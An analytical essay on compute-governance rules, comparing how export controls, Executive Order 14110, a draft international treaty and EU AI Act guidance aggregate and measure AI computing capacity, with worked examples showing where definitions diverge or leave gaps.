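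LPP no longer exists. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it hadn't followed the procedure for repealing it. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury inferred that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed LPP, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

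Before that, the Commerce Department had drafted a rule based on both ownership and location. Its top tier covered 200,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips deployed by one organisation in one country, according to Tom's Hardware in *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. An organisation with 150,000 chips in each of two neighbouring countries would have stayed below this tier. The draft also counted chips instead of TPP, so it would have needed a new threshold for every new chip. The department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

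### Counting by shared work

The November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around controls on shipping chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data center that gives Chinese companies, or companies from certain other countries, remote access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s or 200 Blackwell Ultras.

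Capacity at several sites counts together if they are "linked data centers". Holland & Knight describes these as separate sites whose physical or digital networks let them operate as a single pooled resource. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes them as sites that share computing resources or workloads. Neither account mentions a minimum network speed. In this respect the rule is almost the reverse of APP, which treated a connection through software as a reason not to add machines together.

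The sum covers only the computing power that restricted customers can use. A data center with 100,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without crossing the threshold. It is less clear whether two such customers who rent 500 each are counted separately or together. The National Law Review refers to access for "a company", which suggests that each customer has a separate total of 7.9 million TPP. Holland & Knight refers to "companies", which suggests a joint total of 15.8 million.

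Because the rule depends on use, the total can rise without any new hardware. The National Law Review notes that installed chips may need a new authorisation if the data center later uses them to provide restricted access. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that data centers already providing it when the rule took effect have 90 days to get a licence.

### The covered chip cluster

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the broadest aggregation rule of those discussed here. It prohibits a "covered chip cluster" outside monitored facilities. This is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with an aggregate effective computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

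- they are physically co-located
- the bandwidth between separate servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s
- they are networked to perform workloads together

Inspectors would add up the TPP of the individual chips, without a discount, and compare the total with 253,440. Five Blackwell Ultras or two Rubins are enough to exceed it. The draft's examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer, a single Nvidia cabinet with 72 Blackwell chips, and three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building.

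The bandwidth condition avoids the ambiguity in the executive order because it explicitly adds up the connections between servers. But if thirty offices each have one server with a 1 Gbit/s internet connection, the connections could add up to 30 Gbit/s, and the offices might count as a networked cluster even if they have never exchanged any data. The treaty would need to specify whether the condition refers to the capacity of the cables or the capacity the servers can use to reach each other.

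Co-location is also awkward when the chips have different owners. Many companies rent space in shared data centers. If two of them each keep an eight-chip H100 server in the same building, they are exactly at the limit. If a third adds the same kind of server, all three belong to a prohibited cluster, although none owns more than eight chips or knows what the others have. It would be sensible to make the building's operator responsible, since it knows who its tenants are and can refuse the third server.

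### Why the sum overstates joint speed

The treaty, LPP and the executive order all add up the speeds of the individual chips, so a thousand chips count as a thousand times one chip. Chips working on the same job are slower than this total, because they have to exchange results and wait for each other. In training, for example, each group of chips processes a different part of the data and calculates adjustments to the model's weights. The groups must then combine these adjustments before starting the next step.

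For one step of such a job:

joint rate = operations in the step ÷ (calculating time of the slowest machine + waiting time for the exchange)

If N identical machines each calculate at rate r, this becomes:

joint rate = N × r × T ÷ (T + c)

T is the time each machine spends calculating, and c is the extra time needed to exchange results. Machines that can exchange results while they calculate have a smaller c.

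If a step takes 10 seconds of calculation and 2.5 seconds of exchange, the machines reach 80 percent of the sum of their speeds. If the operator doubles the number of machines and the exchange takes as long as before, the calculation takes 5 seconds, the share falls to 67 percent, and the cluster runs 1.67 times as fast. A single slow machine can lower the share almost as much. If one machine in a thousand needs 12 seconds instead of 10, the other 999 wait for it, and the original cluster's share falls from 80 percent to 69 percent.

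CTP tried to correct for such losses with its coefficients, under which 100,000 processors with fast links but no shared memory count as about 30,000. A modern regulator could write new coefficients, but they would depend on the network, the software and the model, all of which engineers constantly improve. Adding the individual ratings may overstate the joint speed but can't understate it, as long as those ratings are true peaks. Overstating is the safer error for a prohibition, as it is with peak rates.

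### Training across slow links

The formula also shows why a network threshold once seemed reasonable. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion weights at two sites, and each step takes 10 seconds of calculation. After every step, each site must send the other an adjustment for every weight. At two bytes per weight, this is 200 gigabytes, which takes 64 seconds over a 25 Gbit/s link. Each step therefore takes 74 seconds in total, so the two sites together work at only 27 percent of the speed of one site alone.

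This changes if the sites exchange results less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had each group of chips, or worker, train a full copy of the model on its own share of the data for hundreds of steps. The method then averages the changes in the workers' weights, uses a second optimisation rule to apply the average to the shared model, and sends the updated model back to every worker. With eight workers, it matched the quality of fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. The models tested were small, with at most 400 million weights.

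If the two sites in the example exchange results every 500 steps over the same link, they calculate for 5,000 seconds and then communicate for 64, so they reach 99 percent of their combined speed. Over a 1 Gbit/s link, a hundredth of the executive order's threshold, the exchange takes 1,600 seconds and they still reach 76 percent.

*Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reduced the traffic further. Its workers exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training while the data travels, and send the changes as 4-bit numbers. The switch to 4-bit numbers alone would cut the exchange over the 1 Gbit/s link from 1,600 seconds to 400, and the two sites would reach 93 percent of their combined speed. If they also kept calculating during those 400 seconds, they would lose almost no speed. A second Google paper from 2025, on scaling laws for DiLoCo, found that the method keeps working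 well, and predictably, as models grow, and that with good tuning it improves more with size than ordinary synchronised training does.

Prime Intellect, a company that organises distributed training, has used a version of the method over the public internet. In 2024 it trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 servers across three continents, with 112 H100s in total. Under APP's Note 5, the group would have rated no higher than one server. The executive order's definition would not have combined the servers either, because they were not in one data center. Under the draft treaty they would be a networked cluster seven times the permitted size, but only because they performed a workload together.

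The treaty's limit on unmonitored hardware depends heavily on that last condition. A hundred separate groups of sixteen H100s, running at half speed and connected over the internet with little loss, would reach the treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, while one group would need four years. Memory wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes, and ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes per weight, so each group could hold a copy of a model with several tens of billions of weights.

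A hundred groups may not work well. Most published tests use far fewer, and INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a tenth of the treaty's limit. The quality of the model tends to fall as the number of workers rises, so an operator might need more calculations to get the same model, and the 15 days could become a month or two. That is still much less than the four years that the limit on cluster size seems to guarantee.

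Links between machines matter even less for inference. Copies of a model that answer unrelated requests don't need to exchange data, so a company can serve customers from fifty sites with only enough bandwidth to carry questions and answers. Because a limit on calculations per second largely concerns inference, a rule based on fast networks would miss most of what such a company can do with its hardware.

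### How the rules compare

The table's last column applies each rule to two sites that belong to one company and train one model together over a 1 Gbit/s link. The H100 figures use dense 64-bit Tensor Core rates for the first three rows, dense 16-bit rates for the executive order and the 2024 proposal, and TPP for the rest.

| Rule | Sign that machines are one | How speeds combine | Threshold | In H100s | Adds up the two sites? |
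|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTP, 1991–2006 | Shared memory or special hardware | Sum with discounts of 25 to 70 percent, or more for slow links | 190,000 MTOPS (from 2003) | Less than 1 | No |
| APP, 2006 | Shared memory or special hardware | Sum of 64-bit rates × 0.3 or 0.9 | 0.75 WT | Less than 1 | No |
| US supercomputer definition, 2022 | Space of 41,600 cubic feet | Straight sum | 100 petaFLOPS at 64 bits | 1,500 | No |
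| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | One data center, over 100 Gbit/s | Straight sum | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | No |
| Proposed US reporting rule, 2024 | Over 300 Gbit/s | Straight sum | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | No |
| License Exception LPP, 2025–2026 | Same parent company | Sum of TPP received in a year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 a year | Yes |
| US remote access rule, 2026 | Same site or linked sites | Sum of TPP that restricted customers can use | 12 million TPP | 760 | Probably |
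| Draft treaty | Same place, over 25 Gbit/s, or shared workload | Sum of TPP | 253,440 TPP | 16 | Yes |

None of the rules that depend on a special network, a fast network or a single location would add the two sites' speeds together. Lowering the bandwidth threshold wouldn't help much, because a threshold low enough to include a 1 Gbit/s link would also include most computers on the internet, and the operator could respond by exchanging results even less often.

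Ownership is a better starting point because a company can't change it by rewiring machines and usually has records of what it has bought. A cap could apply to the combined speed of all the machines that one parent company owns or rents, wherever they are, plus any outside machines working on the same job. Counting the company's owned and rented machines requires only an inventory. Including outside machines is necessary because several companies could otherwise pool their hardware to avoid the cap, but it is much harder to do, since the evidence that the machines are working together is in their software and may last only as long as the job.

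Counting by owner also combines machines that do unrelated work. This matters little if the cap is 10^20 operations per second, because only a handful of companies own that much hardware. If the cap is sixteen H100s, counting by owner would affect thousands of ordinary firms and universities. A low cap therefore needs the narrower conditions of shared location and shared work, even though they are easier to evade.

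## Measuring the rate of a running system

An operator can look up the peak rate of its chips but has to estimate the achieved rate, starting from either the hardware or the model. AI developers already use both methods to estimate the total calculations used in training, and the European Commission (2025) describes them in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models.

### Two ways to estimate the rate

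The hardware method multiplies three numbers:

rate = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on 50,000 H100s, using 16-bit numbers, and the chips average 20 percent of their peak. The rate is 50,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.20, or about 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is just below 10^19 FLOP/s, the cap in *A Narrow Path*.

The model method starts from the text the model processes:

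rate ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second + attention

Active parameters are the weights the model uses for a given token, and each takes two operations per token. If the company's model has 100 billion active parameters and processes 50 million tokens per second, the first term is 10^19 FLOP/s.

The token count has to include what the model reads as well as what it writes. If prompts make up 45 million of the 50 million tokens and the company counts only the answers, it will report a tenth of the real rate.

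*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that the two methods usually give similar training totals and differ by at most a factor of two. The study favours the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But the hardware method can't separate the calculations of two models that share a chip, so an operator whose limit applies to one model may have to use the model method.

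### Corrections to the model estimate

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If the example model has a trillion parameters in total but uses 100 billion per token, an operator who counts them all will report 10^20 FLOP/s, ten times the correct figure. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, can overcount in the same way because it uses the total number of parameters when the active number is unavailable.

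An unusual model design can also make the estimate wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on 288 Nvidia chips where the training software reported 54 percent utilisation, but counters on the chips measured 26 percent. The software had used the wrong formula for a part of the model that works on compressed data.

Long inputs matter because of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. For every earlier token, each layer of the model multiplies and adds twice, once to score how relevant that token is and once to mix in its content. For one new token, this gives:

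attention operations ≈ 4 × layers × heads × head dimension × earlier tokens

Heads are comparisons that a layer makes in parallel, and the head dimension is how many values each head compares. In a model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, each of dimension 128, attention takes about 2.6 million operations per earlier token. After 2,000 tokens, attention adds less than 3 percent to the 200 billion operations from the weights. After 76,000 tokens, it takes as much arithmetic as the weights, and the simple formula gives half the true rate.

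Erben and colleagues found that leaving out such details changed the estimated training total of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model by only about 6 percent. But about 95 percent of that training used texts of around 8,000 tokens. A programming agent that keeps a large body of code in its input may spend most of its time processing much longer texts.

The European Commission lets providers ignore attention if the model has significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of input tokens. This condition excludes almost nothing, because a model with a billion parameters would meet it even with an input of a billion tokens. The Commission probably meant the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. The example model has a width of 8,192, so its provider could then ignore attention only for inputs well below 98,000 tokens.

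Cached inputs, such as a chatbot's standard instructions or the earlier part of a conversation, lower the rate because the model doesn't process them again. Suppose the company's model processes 50 million tokens per second and reuses another 30 million from the cache. If the company counts all 80 million, it will report 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 60 percent too high. The cached tokens still count as earlier tokens in the attention formula, since the model compares each new token with them.

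Many operators speed up text generation by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens and the main model check all the guesses in one pass. These draft tokens raise the rate of calculation. The main model keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own. Suppose a draft model with 2 billion parameters guesses four tokens and the main model accepts two. The user receives three tokens, but the main model has processed five. Each delivered token then takes about 3.4 × 10^11 operations, including the draft model's work, instead of 2 × 10^11. A company that counts only delivered tokens will therefore underreport its operations by about 40 percent.

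Discarded draft tokens should count, because the chips did the calculations and the user got the answer sooner as a result. The Commission's guidelines treat artificial training data similarly. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the calculations behind all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible.

### What "GPU utilisation" measures

The hardware method depends heavily on the utilisation figure, and the most familiar figure is the wrong one to use because it measures only how often the chip is running something. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines the utilisation of its graphics processing units (GPUs) as the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the chip. The sample period is between a sixth of a second and one second. *torch.cuda.utilization*, a function in the popular AI programming library PyTorch,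 returns the same figure.

This percentage measures how much of the time the chip is busy, not how many operations it performs. An H100 generating text for one user may show close to 100 percent because a program is always running, while it performs at most 0.3 percent of its peak operations per second. An operator who put 100 percent into the formula would overstate the rate by a factor of about 300.

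Hardware performance counters, which are circuits that record events on the chip, come closer to the number of operations, but the operator has to choose the right counter. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a guide to its monitoring software, describes one reading that gives the share of time in which the chip's processors had work assigned to them, including time spent waiting for memory. Another reading, the useful one for AI, gives the share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores were active.

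Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, turn that reading into an estimate of utilisation:

utilisation ≈ Tensor Core activity × (current clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Clock speed matters because a chip that slows down to save power does fewer operations per second, even if it is active in every cycle. If the Tensor Cores are active in 25 percent of cycles and the clock runs at 80 percent of its maximum, utilisation is 20 percent.

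In controlled tests of matrix multiplication, this estimate came within two percentage points of the utilisation calculated from the mathematics, after a correction for padding. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and pad incomplete blocks with zeros, so they do more operations than the model needs. The extra work averaged 2 to 5 percent for large matrices but could exceed 50 percent for small ones. At 20 percent utilisation, an error of two percentage points changes the reported rate by a tenth.

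The agreement was looser in practice, with a correlation of 0.78 between the counter estimate and self-reported utilisation across 608 training jobs. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the self-reported values, including the 54 percent figure, so the correlation probably understates how accurate the counters are.

The counters still leave some work for the operator:

- **Number format.** The Tensor Core reading is the same for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so the operator has to know the format to choose the right peak rate. Where a chip mixes formats, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the shortest one, which may overstate the rate but won't understate it. On an H100 this hardly matters if the limit weights operations by bit length, as TPP does.
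- **Other circuits.** In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025), about 6 percent of jobs used only the 32-bit circuits outside the Tensor Cores. The Tensor Core reading would put their rate at almost zero.
- **Missing readings.** Nvidia's monitoring software returns blanks while an engineer pauses it to use another tool. On some chips it can also return false zeros if the operator requests incompatible readings too often. A regulator could require operators to fill such gaps with the peak rate, so that nobody gains by switching the counters off.

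### What a cloud provider can see

When a company rents its chips, the cloud provider may be able to do some of the measuring. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and co-authors, distinguishes theoretical compute accounting, based on the rented chips' peak speed and the rental time, from empirical accounting, based on measurements from the machines. The table shows what a provider can learn from each kind of record.

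| Record | Examples | What it shows about the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The peak rate and the largest possible total |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Roughly how busy the chips are and which ones work together |
| Machine | Activity of the chips' cores and memory | The achieved rate |
| Customer's code and data | Model size, number of tokens | The rate by the model method |

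*Governing Through the Cloud* reports that providers already collect billing and cluster records, and that some collect machine records too. Providers normally don't inspect a customer's code or data, so they can't use the model method unless the customer supplies the numbers. Power use doesn't rise in proportion to the calculation rate, so it gives only a rough estimate, which a provider would need to calibrate for each type of chip.

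Billing records are the easiest to use but give only an upper bound. Providers bill in chip-hours. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that these can be converted to a total number of operations. The example company uses 1.2 million chip-hours a day. At full speed that is 4.3 × 10^24 operations, or an average of 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, five times the achieved rate. The same bill could come from 100,000 chips running for twelve hours, with twice the peak rate, so the provider has to keep the start and end times as well as the total.

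Heim and co-authors give another reason for their recommendation to record both speed and total operations. A customer could divide a training run among several providers and stay below the reporting threshold for that total at each of them, but the high speed of the rented clusters might still alert the providers.

Counter-based monitoring has become more practical since Heim and co-authors wrote in 2024. Pedersen and colleagues developed their method because only about 20 percent of the workloads on a group of Nvidia's internal clusters reported their own utilisation. The counters measure the rest without changing users' programs. NVIDIA Run:ai's *GPU Profiling Metrics* describes how to display the same kinds of readings in cluster-management software. But reading the counters requires administrator rights, so a provider that gives a customer full control of a machine may need that customer's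 cooperation.

### Choosing the time window

Suppose the company's 50,000 H100s together run at 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s for twenty hours a day. In the four busiest hours, they switch every minute between that rate and 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which averages 1.2 × 10^19. The table applies a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s to this pattern. The last column shows how long the cluster could run at its full 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s if it were idle for the rest of the averaging window.

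| Window | Highest average (FLOP/s) | Result | Time allowed at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 2 × 10^19 | Over the cap | 0.2 seconds in every second |
| One hour | 1.2 × 10^19 | Over the cap | 12 minutes in every hour |
| One day | 5.3 × 10^18 | Under the cap | 4.9 hours in every day |

With a cap of 1.5 × 10^19, the company would pass the hourly test as well and fail only the one-second test.

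All three windows allow the same total of about 8.6 × 10^23 operations a day, but they differ in how far an operator can concentrate those operations. A daily window would let the company run at nearly five times the cap for almost five hours, which may be long enough for a cyberattack. If the window is a fixed calendar day, the company could use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after, and run at full speed for almost ten hours. A rolling window prevents this because it applies the limit to any 24 consecutive hours.

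A one-second window is technically possible. Nvidia's monitoring software takes a reading every second by default and can take one every tenth of a second. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's newer interface accumulates counts continuously and so misses no spikes between readings. The operator would still have to line up the readings of 50,000 chips to within a fraction of a second before adding them.

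Such a short window would also flag harmless variation. A training run that calculates for 10 seconds and then exchanges results for 2.5 seconds may average 10^19 FLOP/s, but it runs at 1.25 × 10^19 FLOP/s while it calculates. An average over a rolling hour seems a better basis for the main limit. A regulator worried about sudden bursts could add a higher cap on the rate in any one second, or limit the peak rate of the hardware.

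### The European Commission's estimation rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers therefore have to estimate their training totals, and the Commission lets them choose between two formulas:

total = chips × seconds × peak rate per chip × utilisation

total ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

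In the provider's best judgement, the estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers may have to make the estimate before training ends. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Assuming 50 percent utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 20 percent, it would have been 2.6 × 10^23. Assuming a utilisation figure can cause an error much larger than 30 percent, so a provider near the threshold would need to measure utilisation.

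Much of this also applies to a rate. Dividing the hardware formula by the number of seconds gives the rate formula, and the documentation rules could apply unchanged. The Commission counts operations equally whatever their precision, which suits a cap in raw FLOP/s but not one weighted by bit length.

The Commission's exclusions are harder to apply to a rate. Providers may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments with artificial data and calculations that they repeat to save memory. A developer can use its records to subtract these from a training total. But a counter on a chip registers them like any other operation, so an operator would have to identify them continuously to exclude them.

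The 30 percent margin also affects a rate differently from a training run's total. Short-term variations in utilisation average out over a training run of several months, but they may not over an hour. An operator that serves the public doesn't control demand, so the rate can rise before the operator has finished estimating it. If a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s came with the same margin, a company that reported 8 × 10^18 could be running at 1.04 × 10^19. It would have to report less than 7.7 × 10^18 to be sure it was under the cap.

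### Working out an error range

The table gives plausible ranges for the example company. The number of chips varies because some are out of service and others are on loan from another cluster. The range for utilisation is three percentage points either way, the largest error Pedersen and colleagues report for their controlled tests before the padding correction. The average number of active parameters is uncertain because the company serves versions of different sizes.

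| Input | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | 49,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| Utilisation | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| **Rate from hardware (FLOP/s)** | **8.2 × 10^18** | **9.9 × 10^18** | **1.16 × 10^19** |
| Active parameters | 95 billion | 100 billion | 105 billion |
| Tokens per second | 47.5 million | 50 million | 52.5 million |
| Extra for attention | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| **Rate from model (FLOP/s)** | **9.3 × 10^18** | **1.1 × 10^19** | **1.3 × 10^19** |

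The low and high rates assume that every error goes in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the operator can instead square the percentages, add them and take the square root. For the hardware method, errors of 2 percent in the chip count and 15 percent in utilisation combine to 15.1 percent, so counting the chips more carefully would barely improve the result. If the operator doesn't measure utilisation, the range is far wider. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as typical for training, which would put the same 50,000 chips between 9.9 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

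Both ranges in the table include 10^19, so the company can't be certain whether it is under the cap. Erben and colleagues propose combining the two methods with a harmonic mean, which gives about 1.04 × 10^19. But a harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so estimates of 10^19 and 2 × 10^19 would give 1.33 × 10^19. For a prohibition, it would be safer to use the higher estimate until the operator has explained why the two differ.

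The law also has to specify which figure must be under the cap. If it is the high end of the hardware range, the company has to slow down by about 14 percent, to a best estimate of 8.5 × 10^18. If it is the best estimate, the company complies under the hardware method but not under the model method. The Commission's guidelines let providers choose their method, and under a speed limit an operator this close to the cap would choose whichever gives the lower result. A regulator should therefore fix the method in advance or require both.

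## One AI service rated under different definitions

In this invented case, an operator runs one model with 100 billion active parameters at three sites in different cities. Each site has 40,000 H100s in eight-chip servers on a fast InfiniBand network, but only ordinary internet connections link the sites. A million people are using the model at once, and it processes 50 million tokens per second, including the tokens it reads. The law limits AI to 10^20 operations per second and gives no further details.

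The peak rates below use NVIDIA's listed figures for the SXM version of the H100, halved for the dense rows. The operator counts the model's actual work as two operations per parameter for each token, leaving out attention. The table's first eight rows rate the service against the limit in different ways, and the last three apply existing or proposed rules to the service.

| Choice behind the number | Calculation | Operations per second | Verdict |
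|---|---|---|---|
| One site, peak, 16 bits, dense | 40,000 × 9.895 × 10^14 | 3.96 × 10^19 | Under |
| One site, peak, 8 bits, dense | 40,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 | 7.9 × 10^19 | Under |
| One site, peak, 8 bits, sparse | 40,000 × 3.958 × 10^15 | 1.58 × 10^20 | Over |
| Three sites, peak, 16 bits, dense | 120,000 × 9.895 × 10^14 | 1.19 × 10^20 | Over |
| Three sites, peak, 8 bits, sparse | 120,000 × 3.958 × 10^15 | 4.75 × 10^20 | Over |
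| Three sites, achieved, if they were training at 40% of 16-bit peak | 0.4 × 1.19 × 10^20 | 4.75 × 10^19 | Under |
| Three sites, achieved, serving the present users | 2 × 10^11 × 50 million | 10^19 | Under |
| One user's share | 2 × 10^11 × 50 | 10^13 | Under |
| Executive Order 14110: one data center, theoretical maximum | As in the first three rows | 3.96 × 10^19 to 1.58 × 10^20 | Report only if sparse rates count |
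| Draft treaty: sum of TPP, threshold of 16 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents per site | 3.96 × 10^19 at 16 bits | Over the treaty's threshold at every site |
| APP: fastest single server, 64 bits, weight of 0.3 | 8 × 67 trillion × 0.3 | 1.6 × 10^14 weighted (161 WT) | Far under |

The highest rate is 47.5 million times the lowest. Replacing sparse rates with dense ones halves the rate, and so does moving from 8 bits to 16. Using the achieved rate instead of the peak divides it by about 12, because the service runs at 8.4 percent of its 16-bit peak. Counting one user instead of all of them divides it by a million. The system boundary therefore affects the rate far more than all the other choices combined, but the number format alone can change whether a single site exceeds the limit.

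The total also depends on which version of the H100 the operator bought. *H100*, a specification page for the University of Tübingen's computing cluster, lists the PCIe version's 16-bit rate as 1,513 trillion calculations per second with sparsity, or 756.5 trillion without. If the operator had bought that version, its three sites would total 9.1 × 10^19 at 16 bits without sparsity, which is under the limit. With the NVL version, they would total 1.003 × 10^20, about 0.3 percent over the limit. An inspector whose delivery records list only "120,000 H100s" couldn't tell whether the operator was over the limit.

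The date of the specification can matter too. When it announced the chip, NVIDIA (2022) gave preliminary dense 16-bit rates of 1,000 trillion for the SXM version and 800 trillion for the PCIe version, about 1 percent and 6 percent higher than the later figures. Neither difference changes a result here, but an operator with 130,000 PCIe chips would be above the limit under the preliminary figure and below it under the later one.

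### Verdicts under the written rules

The executive order's cluster test (Federal Register, 2023) doesn't mention sparsity. The operator could argue that sparse rates are irrelevant because it has not pruned its model. An official could reply that the order refers to the theoretical maximum, regardless of how the operator uses the chips. If the official won, the operator would have to report the location and total computing power of each of the three clusters, and they could then disagree again about whether to use sparse rates to calculate those totals.

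The Commerce Department's proposed replacement would have avoided that argument. It specifies speeds "without sparsity" and counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations (Federal Register, 2024). It doesn't specify a number format, but under these rules each site of 40,000 H100s is below the threshold at both 16 and 8 bits, so the operator would not have to report it.

Under the treaty, this operator may run its chips only in a monitored facility, regardless of these details. The treaty uses dense rates weighted by bit length, and each site has 2,500 times the capacity permitted for an unmonitored cluster. A note to the treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It describes the threshold as twice the limit given as clearly safe in the book of the same name. Halving the threshold, or raising it a thousandfold, would not change the result for this operator.

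APP gives almost the opposite result, because the Bureau of Industry and Security rates a cluster on InfiniBand by its fastest server. The three sites together therefore get the same rating as one server with eight chips, which is less than a six-hundred-thousandth of the limit.

### If the sites train one model together

Suppose the operator stops serving the public and uses all three sites for one training run. If the law adds up machines that work on the same job, the three clusters of 3.96 × 10^19 count as one of 1.19 × 10^20 at 16 bits, which moves the operator from under the limit to over it. If the law uses the achieved rate, the operator's figure rises almost fivefold, from 10^19 to 4.75 × 10^19, but stays under the limit.

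Under the 2024 proposal, the result depends on the speed of the links between the sites. The proposal dropped the executive order's condition that the machines be in a single data center, so sites joined by links of more than 300 Gbit/s could count as one cluster, which the operator would have to report. However, the explanatory part of the document refers to "networking", while the proposed regulation itself refers to "data center networking". An operator could argue that a cable between two cities is not data center networking. With slower links, the sites would count as separate under either wording, even if they trained the model almost as fast.

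Under the executive order, the result for the cluster would not change, because the sites are still three data centers. However, the run would pass 10^26 operations after about 24 days, so the operator would have to report the model. Until the Commerce Secretary set other conditions, the order's separate instructions for cloud providers covered a foreign customer's model only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the single-data-center test. A foreign customer that spread the same run over these three sites could therefore fall outside those instructions.

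The treaty already covers every site, so joining them doesn't change their status as clusters. The training run would exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in less than six hours. The treaty counts training operations either as 16-bit equivalents or as raw operations in the format used, whichever is higher. If the operator switched to 8-bit numbers and still reached 40 percent of peak, the run would exceed the limit in about three hours, although the number of H100-equivalents would be the same. The APP rating stays at 161 WT.

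Aguirre's cap on total training computation applies to the training run, which would reach 10^27 operations after about eight months. His speed cap doesn't apply during the run, because the Inference Compute Rate measures the calculations between one output and the next. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human place a model above either cap in the highest of five risk tiers, which prohibits training and deployment until an international agreement lifts the cap.

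### If cooperating agents replace the users

Suppose the operator returns to the original arrangement but replaces the million users with a million agents. Each agent processes 50 tokens per second, the same rate as each user's conversation, but the agents all work on one problem and read each other's results. The chips do the same amount of arithmetic, so the total achieved rate stays at 10^19, and every verdict based on peak speed stays the same.

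Only the row for one user's share changes. When the conversations were unrelated, a regulator who traced causes could treat each one as a separate system running at 10^13 operations per second. Because the agents' outputs depend on each other, the same regulator would now find one system running at 10^19. That rate is a million times higher but only a tenth of the limit, so the service still complies.

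The result does change at lower thresholds. Aguirre would require operators to report systems that run at 10^18 calculations per second or more, and 100,000 of these agents are enough to reach that speed. If the operator divided the million agents into a thousand isolated groups of a thousand, each group would run at 10^16 and the operator would not have to report any of them. *A Narrow Path* sets its cap at 10^19, which the million agents would match exactly.

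The operator could also give the agents more work without buying any chips. Processing ten times as many tokens per second would raise the achieved rate to 10^20. That is 84 percent of the chips' dense 16-bit peak, which is unrealistic, but only 42 percent of their dense 8-bit peak, which may be possible if the agents mostly read long texts.

### If the operator buys newer chips

The last change replaces every H100 with the Blackwell chip used in Nvidia's GB200 systems, keeping 40,000 chips at each site and the same million users. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the chip's dense rates as 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits.

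At 8 bits, one site has a peak of 2 × 10^20, so it is now over the limit whether or not sparsity is counted. The operator would have to report each site under the 2024 proposal if 8-bit operations count. At 16 bits, one site's peak is exactly 10^20. The executive order covers a cluster "having" that capacity, while the 2024 proposal covers only a cluster with more, so a 16-bit count would require a report only under the order.

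The result for training at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak would also reverse, since the three sites would reach 1.2 × 10^20 calculations per second. The achieved rate for the present users would stay at 10^19 and one user's share at 10^13, because the new chips would do the same work and spend more time idle. Utilisation would fall from 8.4 percent to 3.3 percent of the 16-bit peak.

The effect on APP depends on which Blackwell system the operator buys. In the GB200 rack, Nvidia's own NVLink network connects 72 chips. The bureau's guide adds together processors on proprietary networks, so the rack would probably count as one machine. Nvidia lists 2,880 trillion 64-bit operations per second for it, which gives 864 WT, over five times the rating of an H100 server. The newer GB300 rack has the same 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, but Nvidia lists only 100 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which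 gives 30 WT.

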